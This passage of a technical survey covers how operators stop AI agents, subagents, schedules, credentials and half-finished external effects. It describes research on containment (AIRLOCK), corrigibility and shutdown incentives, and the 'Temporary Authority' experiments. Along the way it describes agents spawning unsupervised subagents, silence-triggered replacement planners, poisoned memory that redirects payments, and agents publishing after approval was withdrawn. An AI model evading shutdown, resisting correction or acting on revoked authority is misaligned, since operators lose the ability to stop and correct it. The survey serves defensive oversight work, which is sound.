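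The keys also have to stay the same when a framework repeats an action. If a retry creates a new key, SoundGate treats a repeated card payment as a new action. It also can't recall an action it has already released. If SoundGate itself fails, tools must not act, which is safer but also stops legitimate work.

Blocking an agent's actions does not end the processes it has already started. Cursor's "sleep 300" command would have kept running even with SoundGate in place. So would a build that used the processor and wrote to the project's folder, unless Linux restricted those writes. A Linux control group can end the build, but only if the build is running on the same computer.

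## Stopping delegated subagents, and detecting that all their work has ended

A Linux control group can end every program that a subagent runs on the operator's own computer. If the subagent runs on another company's servers, the operator can only ask that company's software to stop it.

Suppose a company asks an agent, the planner, to organise a conference. The planner starts a flights agent on the company's own servers and sends the venue booking to a hotel group's agent, which passes the lunch order to a caterer's agent. The agents form a tree with the planner at the root, two subagents below it, and the caterer's agent below the hotel group's. Three companies run the four agents, and the planner doesn't deal directly with the caterer's agent.

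In the LangGraph support forum post *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a developer called sudokpr described three levels of agents running as separate services. When a user clicked "cancel", the signal had to reach the deepest agent still working. The reply listed commands that cancel one run, many runs at once, or a run when its connection drops. None of these commands finds the deeper agents automatically, so the developer would still have to make each level pass the cancellation to the next.

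### What a cancellation promises

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The delegating agent can see the remote agent's advertised skills and the status of its task, but not its tools, memory or plans. If the delegating agent asks to cancel the task, the remote agent's server will try, but according to the A2A specification, "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished or reached a stage at which the remote agent doesn't support cancellation.

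The planner can also request a list of tasks, but a server must show each client only the tasks that client may access. The lunch order is a task between the hotel group and the caterer, so the planner would not normally see it. A lack of updates is also weak evidence that a task has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel command in one of Google's services, tells callers to expect no more updates after a cancellation, if the agent supports cancellation, but a task that kept running without sending updates would look the same.

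The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Its Tasks extension lets a server return a task identifier immediately and do the work in the background. The extension became final in May 2026, according to FastMCP, a software library for MCP. Under its specification, *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but does not have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed".

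The agent's side may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. It then cannot find the task again, because the extension has no command for listing tasks. The designers left that command out because a badly configured list could reveal one customer's tasks to another. An operator who wants to know whether the work stopped therefore has to save the task's identifier and keep checking.

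A March 2026 draft of the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, required software that supported cancellation to cancel nested activities as well. By July, the protocol had made this optional. According to its text, some programs can do only one thing at a time, so they can hardly react to a cancellation while they are busy.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, compared the built-in stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols, using official documentation and released software.

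| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The task, if the attempt to cancel it fails |
| LangGraph | One run or many | A tool call that has started |
| AutoGen | A run or the whole runtime | Ordinary tools and the current message |
| CrewAI | Nothing on command; it has only time and repetition limits | Everything, until it reaches a limit |
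| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, now or after the current turn | Ordinary tools |
| MCP | A request or a task | The work, if the server ignores the request |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received messages |

"Ordinary tools" are the ones that run in threads, which Khan also found hard to interrupt. None of the seven systems identifies the agents that have already used a faulty result, so the operator has to trace them by other means.

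### Why checking agents one at a time can fail

Suppose a monitoring program is checking whether all work on the conference has ended. It queries the caterer's agent, which reports that it is idle. A second later, the venue agent sends the caterer's agent an order for 200 lunches and finishes its own work. The monitor then queries the venue agent, which also reports that it is idle. Both reports were accurate, but the order is still in transit, and the caterer's agent will start work when it arrives.

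Asking both agents at the same instant can still miss the order if it is in transit. Zhu and Wang describe the same gap between two service providers. One reports that it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and the other reports an empty queue just before it accepts that message. A reliable check has to account for messages in transit as well as the agents.

### The Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm

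Dijkstra and Scholten solved a version of this problem in their 1980 paper *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, where work starts on one machine and spreads as machines delegate subtasks to their neighbours. They added acknowledgements to the ordinary messages so that the first machine can detect when all the work has ended.

Each agent counts the acknowledgements it is waiting for and the ones it owes. It adds one to the first count when it sends a message and one to the second when it receives one. If both of the receiver's counts were zero before the message arrived, the sender becomes its parent, and the receiver acknowledges that message only once it is idle and waiting for no acknowledgements itself. It acknowledges all other messages immediately. Once the planner is idle and waiting for no acknowledgements, all the work has ended.

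The table shows the algorithm running on the conference. In each cell, the first number is how many acknowledgements the agent is waiting for, and the second is how many it owes.

| Event | Planner | Flights | Venue | Caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner sends a task to the flights agent and another to the venue agent | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2. Both tasks arrive | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
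| 3. The venue agent sends the lunch order and goes idle | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 4. The order arrives | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 5. The flights agent sends the caterer's agent a list of late arrivals | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 6. The list arrives, and the caterer's agent acknowledges it immediately | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 7. The flights agent finishes and acknowledges its task | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
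| 8. The caterer's agent finishes and acknowledges the order | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 9. The venue agent acknowledges its task | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After event 3, the venue agent is idle and the order has not yet reached the caterer's agent, which is the situation in which the monitor gave the wrong result. But the venue agent is still waiting for one acknowledgement, so it cannot send its own to the planner. The planner's counter cannot reach zero while the order is in transit or the caterer's agent is working on it. This method requires one acknowledgement for every message.

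The algorithm assumes that all the work starts from one agent and that an idle agent starts again only when a message arrives. It also assumes that messages and acknowledgements always get through, and that every agent counts correctly. If the caterer's agent crashes, the planner waits forever, but it never wrongly concludes that the work has ended. It is more dangerous if the venue agent emails the caterer without counting the message, because the planner's counter can then reach zero while someone is still preparing lunch. A timer that wakes an idle agent without a message can cause the same error.

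The algorithm detects when the work has ended but does not stop it. As Zhu and Wang point out, the authority to act can also outlast the work, because a credential or a scheduled job could still cause a new action even when every agent is idle.

### Stopping one agent, a branch or everything

Stopping only the faulty agent is enough if nothing has used its output yet. Suppose the flights agent writes the wrong date in a shared calendar and the caterer's agent reads it. Stopping the flights agent, or even its whole branch, won't then keep the caterer from delivering on the wrong day, because the caterer's agent belongs to the venue agent's branch. Stopping everything would prevent this, but it would also interrupt a venue booking that may be fine.

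Zhan and colleagues built AIRLOCK to stop only the affected work. A supervising program on each computer relays the agents' messages, keeps their credentials and records what each agent reads. When an alert identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK searches these records for every agent that has used it, directly or through another agent. Its default response, *full quarantine*, pauses those agents and blocks their outgoing actions.

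A more selective response, the *optimized cut*, blocks every route from the affected agents to a protected action, such as switching on a lamp, but lets them continue other work. AIRLOCK estimates how much healthy work each possible block would stop, then searches for the set of blocks that closes all the routes while stopping the least healthy work.

A block is useless if it arrives after the action, so AIRLOCK relies on one only if

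now + 50 ms + L < d

where L is the expected delay in reaching the computer, 400 milliseconds by default, and d is the earliest time at which the action could happen. These delays are only predictions. AIRLOCK can therefore impose extra holds at first and lift them after every computer has confirmed its blocks and the central coordinator has caught up with the records.

### The smart-home experiments

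In one experiment, a planning agent gave a home assistant a device schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant used the schedule to answer questions and control a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. An alert came either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after the assistant began work. The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert first and the late alert second.

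| Response | Faulty lamp commands after the alert | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty output | 0 / 13 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the faulty agent's future connections | 17 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
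| Optimized cut | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

Blocking the faulty output after the assistant had read the schedule still let 13 faulty commands go out, as many as with no response. Both versions of AIRLOCK stopped every faulty command and kept the automation running.

When the alert came early, AIRLOCK did worse than blocking the schedule. Blocking kept all 45 answers correct, while AIRLOCK averaged nine correct answers because it stopped the assistant from reading the schedule in only one run out of five. When the alert came late, none of the responses to the alert produced any correct answers, because the wrong entry was already in the assistant's memory. The optimized cut still let the assistant answer, because the experiment did not treat answers as protected actions. That may be tolerable for a lamp schedule, but for medical advice it would be safer if the assistant didn't answer.

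The alert usually left enough time to act. The first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the late alert, while 99% of control commands to the busiest computer took no more than 2.3 seconds. Cancelling commands that were already waiting would have achieved little. In Zhan and colleagues' other test workflows, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, and the rest would have come from later work. When control commands were delayed by an extra four seconds, a version of AIRLOCK that ignored deadlines let a faulty action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through.

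In a second experiment, language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby, using real lamps. The researchers corrupted a booking in the calendar. Without containment, the agents issued 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alerts, but with either version of AIRLOCK they issued none. When the corrupted booking had reached the planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, whereas the optimized cut let the assistant correctly answer all but the one about the room with the corrupted booking.

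Zhan and colleagues also ran the same work under the controls developers already have. Cancelling the faulty agent in A2A prevented further faulty actions in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 but preserved none of the healthy work that was at risk. Both versions of AIRLOCK also prevented them in all 42 runs. The median share of that healthy work preserved was 83% with full quarantine and 100% with the optimized cut. LangGraph can return to an earlier saved state and run the later steps again. This stopped the faulty actions but repeated 25 external actions.

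### When to stop everything

AIRLOCK assumes that agents do not try to evade its supervising programs and that every protected action passes through those programs. Zhan and colleagues exclude adversarial agents from their safety proof. The conference's hotel group and caterer would also have to install the software and accept a shared coordinator, which competing companies might refuse to do.

Most of the tests also supplied an alert that correctly named the source of the fault. When the alert named only a later symptom, AIRLOCK and two simplified versions of it started from that symptom and prevented further faulty actions in 27 of 36 runs. The other nine failed because the original fault had also spread to branches that the symptom did not reveal.

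Scale was a more serious problem. In a test with 63 agents, the coordinator fell about 30 to 90 seconds behind in reading the records, and faulty actions continued in 21 of 22 runs. AIRLOCK never wrongly declared the fault contained.

A selective stop is therefore a good choice when the records are complete, the source of the fault is known and the agents are merely mistaken. If an agent may be evading control, or the records lag behind its actions, the operator can't reliably choose which parts to spare. Stopping everything also interrupts healthy work, but the operator doesn't need to know where the fault has spread.

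### Whether an agent would pass on its shutdown behaviour

An agent might keep its work going by building a subagent outside the supervised system. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed that an agent should create subagents only if they too obey shutdown commands, which would rule this out. The agent in the paper maximises a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. It should also shut down when someone presses a button, and it should neither prevent nor cause the press.

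One design shows why the last requirement is difficult. The agent receives its normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a shutdown utility, U_S, plus compensation for what it has lost. For an action a, the compensation is

θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E means the expected value. If p is the probability of a press, the action's total expected utility is

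(1 − p) · E[U_N | no press, a] + p · (E[U_S | press, a] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a]

The probability p no longer appears in the agent's score, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But the score also omits the case in which someone presses the button, which is the only case in which a subagent's obedience matters. If giving a subagent a working stop control takes even a little effort, the agent scores higher by leaving it out.

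A rule that all subagents must obey shutdown commands has to define what counts as a subagent. It might need to cover a script, a scheduled job, or another company's agent that has agreed to help. A narrow definition leaves loopholes, while a very broad one could give the agent a reason to interfere with other people's software. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements.

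In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a well-organised conference to a badly organised one, but it would have no preference between shutting down today and shutting down tomorrow, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. To cover subagents, a run would have to be counted as lasting until the final subagent stopped. If it were counted as ending when the planner stopped, a subagent that carried on afterwards could still serve the planner's goals.

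*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) deals more directly with agents created by other agents. Its design ranks obeying people and preserving their access to the off switch above completing the task. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of violations that also holds for agents that create other agents, provided that training has instilled these priorities closely enough. The proof does not show how to train a real model to that standard. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules.

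## Schedules, saved instructions and credentials that can restart the work

Suppose the company organising the conference stops the planner and all its subagents. The next morning an agent still emails the hotel with new registration numbers, because the planner had scheduled a daily update. Zhu and Wang use the word *carrier* for anything that can carry an agent's authority past its end. Some carriers restart work at a set time or after an event. Others hold the instructions or permissions that the restarted work needs.

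### How work starts when no agent is running

On Linux, a program called cron keeps a list of commands and times, and starts each command when it is due, even if the agent that added it no longer exists. A command with the schedule "0 9 * * 1-5", for example, runs at 9 a.m. from Monday to Friday.

A *queue* stores messages until a worker process collects them. Many queues delete a message only after the worker confirms it has finished, so if an operator kills the worker halfway through, another worker gets the same message. A *retry record* is a note that an action failed and is due for another attempt. If the operator blocks the planner's access to the hotel's booking system, the booking fails, but software may keep retrying it until somebody restores access.

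A *webhook* lets one service call another's web address whenever a certain event happens, so an incoming email can start an agent. Work started this way is easy to overlook because it has no next run time to show in a list of upcoming runs.

An administrator can set a process supervisor such as systemd to restart a service whenever its process ends, even after SIGKILL. The command "systemctl stop" ends the service without triggering that restart, "disable" keeps it from starting at boot, and "mask" blocks every start. Masking is the closest of the three to a lockout padlock, but any administrator can reverse it.

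### Where two products keep their schedules

Claude Code has three kinds of scheduled task, and ChatGPT has its own. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Task | Where the schedule is | What only interrupts it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, within a session | In the session | Closing the terminal, if someone later resumes the session | Cancelling it, or its expiry after seven days if it repeats |
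| Claude desktop app | On the user's computer | Closing the app or letting the computer sleep | Deleting it in the app |
| Claude cloud | In the user's online account | Pausing it | Deleting it |
| ChatGPT | In the user's online account | Deleting the chat it belongs to, which pauses it | Deleting it from the list of scheduled tasks |

Putting a computer to sleep can delay a scheduled task without cancelling it. When the computer wakes, the Claude desktop app starts one catch-up run for the latest run it missed in the past seven days. Anthropic warns that a task due at 9 a.m. might therefore run at 11 p.m. Deleting the task leaves its instruction file on the disk.

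A cloud task can restart after its access has expired. According to Anthropic, a task whose GitHub connection has expired skips its runs. If the user reconnects within 72 hours, perhaps for an unrelated reason, the task resumes automatically. After 72 hours, it stays off until someone turns it back on. The owner of a company's account can switch off cloud tasks for every member, which is useful when nobody knows who created the task.

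Users may not know about every schedule. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that connecting a financial account may create a weekly update task. Users can also share a task through a link, and anyone who accepts it gets a separate copy that uses the recipient's connected apps. Deleting the original task or the link does not delete those copies.

Checking a tool's own list of tasks helps, but the list can be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tested command-line agents, found that their commands for listing and stopping tasks were unreliable. One scheduled task persisted but did not run while the agent was running without an interactive window. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), scheduled tasks on the personal agent OpenClaw frequently failed to start. A missed run is therefore poor evidence that the schedule is gone.

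### Instructions that a later agent finds

An agent can also restart work because it reads about that work in its saved files. OpenClaw keeps its memory, identity and skills in files on the owner's computer. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the agent loads these files in every session and updates them itself as it learns.

OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", a timer that regularly starts the agent to check a file called HEARTBEAT.md for tasks. *Agents of Chaos* notes that an agent could write a to-do list into this file and work through it over many heartbeats. The owner might not notice, because heartbeat runs do not appear in the chat by default, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026).

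This can happen without any bad intent. If the planner has written "confirm lunch numbers with the caterer every Friday" in the company's shared notes, another agent may read the note and follow it, or recreate the schedule the operator just deleted.

Attackers can use the same route. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent reads a note containing a malicious instruction and saves the instruction to memory. Someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. Removing the note doesn't prevent this because the agent is using the instruction saved in its memory.

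Lu says a shutdown must disable saved instructions and changed configurations, among other things, and advises reviewing any saved state before reusing it. If other agents have already acted on the saved information, their work may have to stop too. Moving memory files to a place that no agent can read preserves useful information and evidence of what happened. Erasing every file would be simpler, but would destroy both.

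Developers can also limit what a saved instruction authorises. In Claude's cloud tasks, the agent treats the saved prompt as its assignment but not as a person's approval for individual actions during the run. This limit does not prevent the run from starting.

### Triggers set off by silence

Some programs start work when a signal stops. A backup server may take over when the main server stops responding, much as a generator starts when mains power fails. An agent could set up a similar backup just to make its work more reliable.

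Suppose the planner signals a program on another server every minute, and the program starts a replacement planner after five minutes of silence. If the operator kills the planner at 12:00 and spends ten minutes looking for leftover schedules, the replacement will start at about 12:05, during the search. Lu therefore advises disabling the waiting program before stopping the agent. If the signal supports a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

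This order works only if the operator knows about the trigger, so Lu's design keeps records of everything an agent starts or schedules, in a place the agents cannot alter. Without such records, searching for triggers first gives a harmful agent more time, but stopping it immediately may start something else. Cutting its network connection doesn't avoid the problem, because that cuts off the signal too. If the agent is already causing damage, stopping it and then watching for new activity is usually better, but nobody can say how long to watch for an unknown trigger.

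Claude Code has a harmless trigger of this type in repeating tasks that set their own pace. Each run should either schedule the next one or end the series. Anthropic says that if a run does neither, Claude Code schedules one more for about 20 minutes later. A user who saw nothing happen for ten minutes could wrongly conclude that the series had ended.

### What revoking a token does

A restarted agent can do little outside its own runtime without permission. Many agents get permission through OAuth, a standard that lets software use a person's account without the password. An *authorization server* gives the agent an *access token*, which the agent sends with each request to a service such as email. The server may also issue a *refresh token*, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

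*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how software asks a server to cancel a token. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens and should be able to cancel access tokens. When a server that can do both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant of permission. When it cancels an access token, it does not have to cancel the refresh token, so the agent may still be able to get a new access token.

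A server asked to cancel a token reports success even if the token is invalid, since there is nothing to cancel. If an operator pastes in a token with one character missing, the server may report success while the real token continues to work. The request must also come from the software to which the server issued the token, so a security team without that software's credentials needs another way to cancel the token, such as an administrator's console.

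How soon a cancelled access token stops working depends on its design. Some tokens are reference numbers, and the email service has to look up what each one permits on the authorization server. That lookup can show that a token has been cancelled, so the email service can refuse it. A *self-contained* token instead lists its permissions and expiry time and carries a digital signature that the email service can check by itself. This is faster and works even if the authorization server is down, but the email service may continue to accept a cancelled token until it expires.

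Agents can also derive tokens from other tokens. In token exchange, the planner requests a weaker token from the authorization server to give to the venue agent. The server then has a record of both tokens, which makes them simpler to revoke. Newer formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let the planner make the weaker token without contacting the server.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. If a user revokes the planner's access, there is no clear way to pass the revocation on immediately to every agent holding a derived token. Even cancelling every token may not stop work the planner has already handed over, like the queued message in Zhu and Wang's example.

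### A revocation, minute by minute

Suppose that at 12:00 the planner receives a refresh token and a self-contained access token that is valid for one hour. At 12:12 the operator revokes both, and the authorization server reports success. At 12:13 the planner sends an email, and the email service accepts the access token because its signature is valid and it has not expired. At 13:00 the access token expires, and the planner cannot get another.

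The remaining window is the token's lifetime minus its age at revocation:

60 − 12 = 48 minutes

An agent making one request a second could make 2,880 requests in those 48 minutes. If the planner had renewed its token just before 12:12, the window would have been almost the full hour. Services may also allow for small differences between clocks, which lengthens the window slightly, so Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the clocks are trustworthy and the possible error has a known limit.

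Microsoft warns that when Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, relies on ordinary one-hour tokens, it may take up to an hour to react to the deletion of a user account.

Microsoft's faster system, *continuous access evaluation*, sends a message to participating services when an administrator revokes a user's access. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this with having services check each token with its issuer. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says the message may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Because it relies on these messages, Microsoft lets the tokens last up to 28 hours.

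| How the service decides whether to accept the token | When the planner loses access |
|---|---|
| It asks the authorization server each time | 12:12, plus any delay between that server's own computers |
| It checks only the token, which lasts five minutes | 12:17 at the latest |
| It receives Microsoft's revocation messages | About 12:27 at the latest |
| It checks only the token, which lasts one hour | 13:00 |
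| It relies on messages, but none arrives, and the token lasts 28 hours | 16:00 the next day |

The last row shows why longer token lifetimes aren't necessarily good, as Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues. They are safe only if the revocation messages get through. An operator should also choose the right event to trigger those messages. Explicitly revoking a user's sessions takes effect within minutes, but removing the user from a group can take up to a day, according to Microsoft.

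South suggests limiting the number of operations a token allows as well as its lifetime. With a limit of 100, the planner could make at most 100 requests after the revocation instead of 2,880. But services that accept the same token would need to share a counter to enforce the limit.

### Permission that ends unless someone renews it

An operator can avoid depending on revocation by giving the agent a *lease*, permission that expires after a short time unless someone outside the agent renews it. The operator stops the agent by not renewing the lease. This also works if the operator's computer fails or loses contact with the agent, because the lease then expires without a renewal. In the earlier example, a lack of contact started new work instead.

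Short-lived access tokens are not enough on their own, because an agent that holds a valid refresh token can keep renewing its own permission. Renewal has to depend on a person or program the agent does not control, and the lease must also cover any permissions the agent has passed on.

A shorter lease cuts off a harmful agent sooner, but it also makes healthy agents more likely to stop when the network fails. If a controller renews a five-minute lease every minute, an agent can keep its permission for up to five minutes after the last renewal. An outage of just over four minutes may stop some healthy agents, and one of five minutes will stop them all. With a one-hour lease renewed every minute, the agents would survive an outage of up to 59 minutes, but the operator might have to wait an hour for a harmful agent to lose access. Frequent renewals also add traffic, since 10,000 agents renewing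 every minute send about 167 requests a second.

Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made services less reliable without eliminating the risks. It now presents long-lived tokens combined with revocation messages as a way to make services more resilient. That is reasonable for office workers who need their email during an outage. For an agent that can make payments or delete data, losing access during an outage is often safer than keeping it. A company can give the same agent a short-lived token for payments and a longer-lived one for reading documents.

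### Removing an agent's identity

Revoking an agent's token or ending its session does not remove its *identity*, the record that a company's systems use to recognise the agent and grant it permissions. South warns that a compromised agent whose access has only been revoked may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat.

Permanent removal, or *de-provisioning*, deletes the agent's identity and all the permissions attached to it. In South's description, a company deletes the agent from its central directory, then notifies every connected system to remove the agent from its access lists. The company also transfers or shuts down anything the agent owns. SCIM, a standard for managing employees' accounts across systems, has a delete command that could start this process, but its extension for AI agents was still a draft in 2025.

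In Entra, Microsoft's directory, an administrator can disable an individual agent or block every agent identity in the company with one policy. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that disabling an agent prevents it from getting new tokens but keeps its identity and records, which helps with an investigation. However, some older Microsoft agents are registered as ordinary applications, so a policy that covers only agent identities would probably miss them.

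Entra groups agents under a shared "blueprint". When an administrator deletes the blueprint, a background task deletes the agents' identities, but Microsoft says this may happen hours or days later. An administrator who needs to stop the agents quickly should therefore disable each one before deleting the blueprint, and should cancel its schedules while someone still has access to the accounts that hold those schedules. Administrators can restore the deleted identities for 30 days.

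## External effects and half-finished work

Deleting the planner's identity stops it from making new bookings but doesn't cancel its existing hotel booking for 200 guests. Zhu and Wang treat the effects an agent committed before losing its authority as historical facts, and they treat compensating for those effects as a separate job from stopping the agent. An operator's options for dealing with an effect depend on how far the action had progressed and what it changed.

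### Four kinds of effect

| Kind of effect | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet committed | An email waiting for approval | Discard it |
| Committed but reversible | A deleted database with a complete backup | Restore it |
| Committed and open only to compensation | A payment, or a rented server | Ask for a refund, or end the rental and pay for the time used |
| Irreversible | An email that someone has read, or a deleted database with no backup | Limit the consequences, for example by sending a correction |

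The deleted database appears twice because its kind depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program undoing the change must already have permission to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. If an agent publishes a customer database and then deletes it, a backup can restore the data but can't undo the customers' loss of privacy.

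Compensating for an action does not fully reverse it. A server rented at $3 an hour costs $72 a day until someone shuts it down, even if the agent that rented it no longer exists. *NaSh* (2025), which proposes safeguards for a command line run by a language model, points out that a cloud service may let a customer undo an action without refunding the payment. Other services may let customers undo an action only within a time limit.

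Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol and judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover from, 18 as open to compensation and 31 as fully restorable. These draft ratings may be too optimistic, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more serious class.

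Even a successful undo can erase someone else's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then another person changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased that person's change in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved it. When both edits were on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

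### Transactions and sagas

Databases have long prevented half-finished work by grouping changes into a *transaction*, which applies either all of them or none. If a program stops before the transaction commits, the database discards the changes. But a transaction that lasts for hours can keep other programs from using data they need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of shorter transactions. The system guarantees that it will either complete them all or run compensating transactions to make up for the ones that went through.

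*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The airline gives refunds, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the email. Suppose the flight costs $400 and the hotel $300, with a $60 cancellation fee, and an operator stops the agent before it books the car. A saga would cancel the hotel and then the flight, and the traveller would lose $60. If the operator also killed the program that runs the saga, the traveller would still have both bookings and a $700 bill.

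The compensation can itself fail. The hotel's system might cancel the room but lose its connection before confirming, so the saga has to send the request again. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* therefore advises developers to record progress and make each step safe to repeat, so that a second request does not produce a second refund. It also recommends leaving some decisions to people. If a customer has booked three flights but the hotel is full, finding another hotel may be better than cancelling the flights.

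Some sagas include a step after which going back makes no sense. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls this step the *pivot*, and the system must complete everything that follows it. Buying a non-refundable flight could be the pivot. An operator who stopped the agent right afterwards would leave the traveller with a flight but no hotel room. Agents should therefore take irreversible steps as late as possible.

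### Holding effects back

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, software that sits between an agent and its tools and sorts the tools' effects by kind. It makes reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, but holds emails until the whole group of actions is ready to commit, telling the agent that they are queued. If the booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations.

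They tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or a time limit had passed. Atomix sent none of them. A saga sent 400, since it could compensate only after the email had left. Restoring the agent to a saved state and retrying sent 200, partly because the retries repeated emails. In a separate test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails.

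Two simpler methods also sent no invalid emails once the researchers adapted them to email, though both methods needed more code for each tool. Atomix depends on developers classifying each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If it releases a payment and the email that should follow then fails repeatedly, it can only record that the job is half done.

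Such systems are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change. Even fewer could undo effects outside the agent.

### Checking permission at the commit point

Delaying an action helps an operator only if a later check takes account of the stop. An agent may get approval at noon, prepare a software release and publish it at 12:10, even though someone withdrew the approval at 12:05. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the action should check the approval in the same indivisible step that applies the change. This check, a *fence*, refuses actions made under withdrawn authority. An action sent after a cancellation would still have to pass it.

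In one test, three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) fixed bugs and published the results. Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval for publication without telling them. The code in all 12 unauthorized releases passed its tests. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a test site it had separate approval to use, as its instructions allowed.

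Telling the agent that its authority has been withdrawn also helps. In another set of tasks, Sonnet completed 30 of 36 jobs without valid authority when it received no notice of a change, and none when it did. Giving it a tool to look up the current status only reduced the number to 22, because it often didn't use the tool. GPT usually used it, and its count fell from 25 to 2. But authority can be withdrawn after the agent last checks, so the service still has to check too.

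Santos-Grueiro's version of the check added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler authorization program, to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. The check is harder to apply when one company grants the approval and another carries out the action. In that case, the first company issues a short-lived, single-use permission. Like a self-contained token, this permission stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval.

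### Why a trading kill function must cancel orders

Financial firms have dealt with these problems for years. A trading program can place an order to buy 10,000 shares at $20 when the price is $21. The order rests in the exchange's order book until someone is willing to sell at $20. If the firm kills the program at 10:00 and the price falls to $20 at 10:05, the firm buys $200,000 of shares with nothing running on its computers. The price may well keep falling, and no program is left to react.

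EU law therefore requires more than a way to stop the program. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. This lets the firm cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

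The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows the firm to combine switches and procedures instead of connecting everything to a single button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders or any subset.

Trading venues need a kill function too. A companion regulation in the handbook of Britain's FCA, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, requires them to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. An agent's operator would benefit from the same service. If the planner's computer failed, the hotel group could cancel all the planner's unconfirmed bookings, provided it had recorded which ones they were.

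### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

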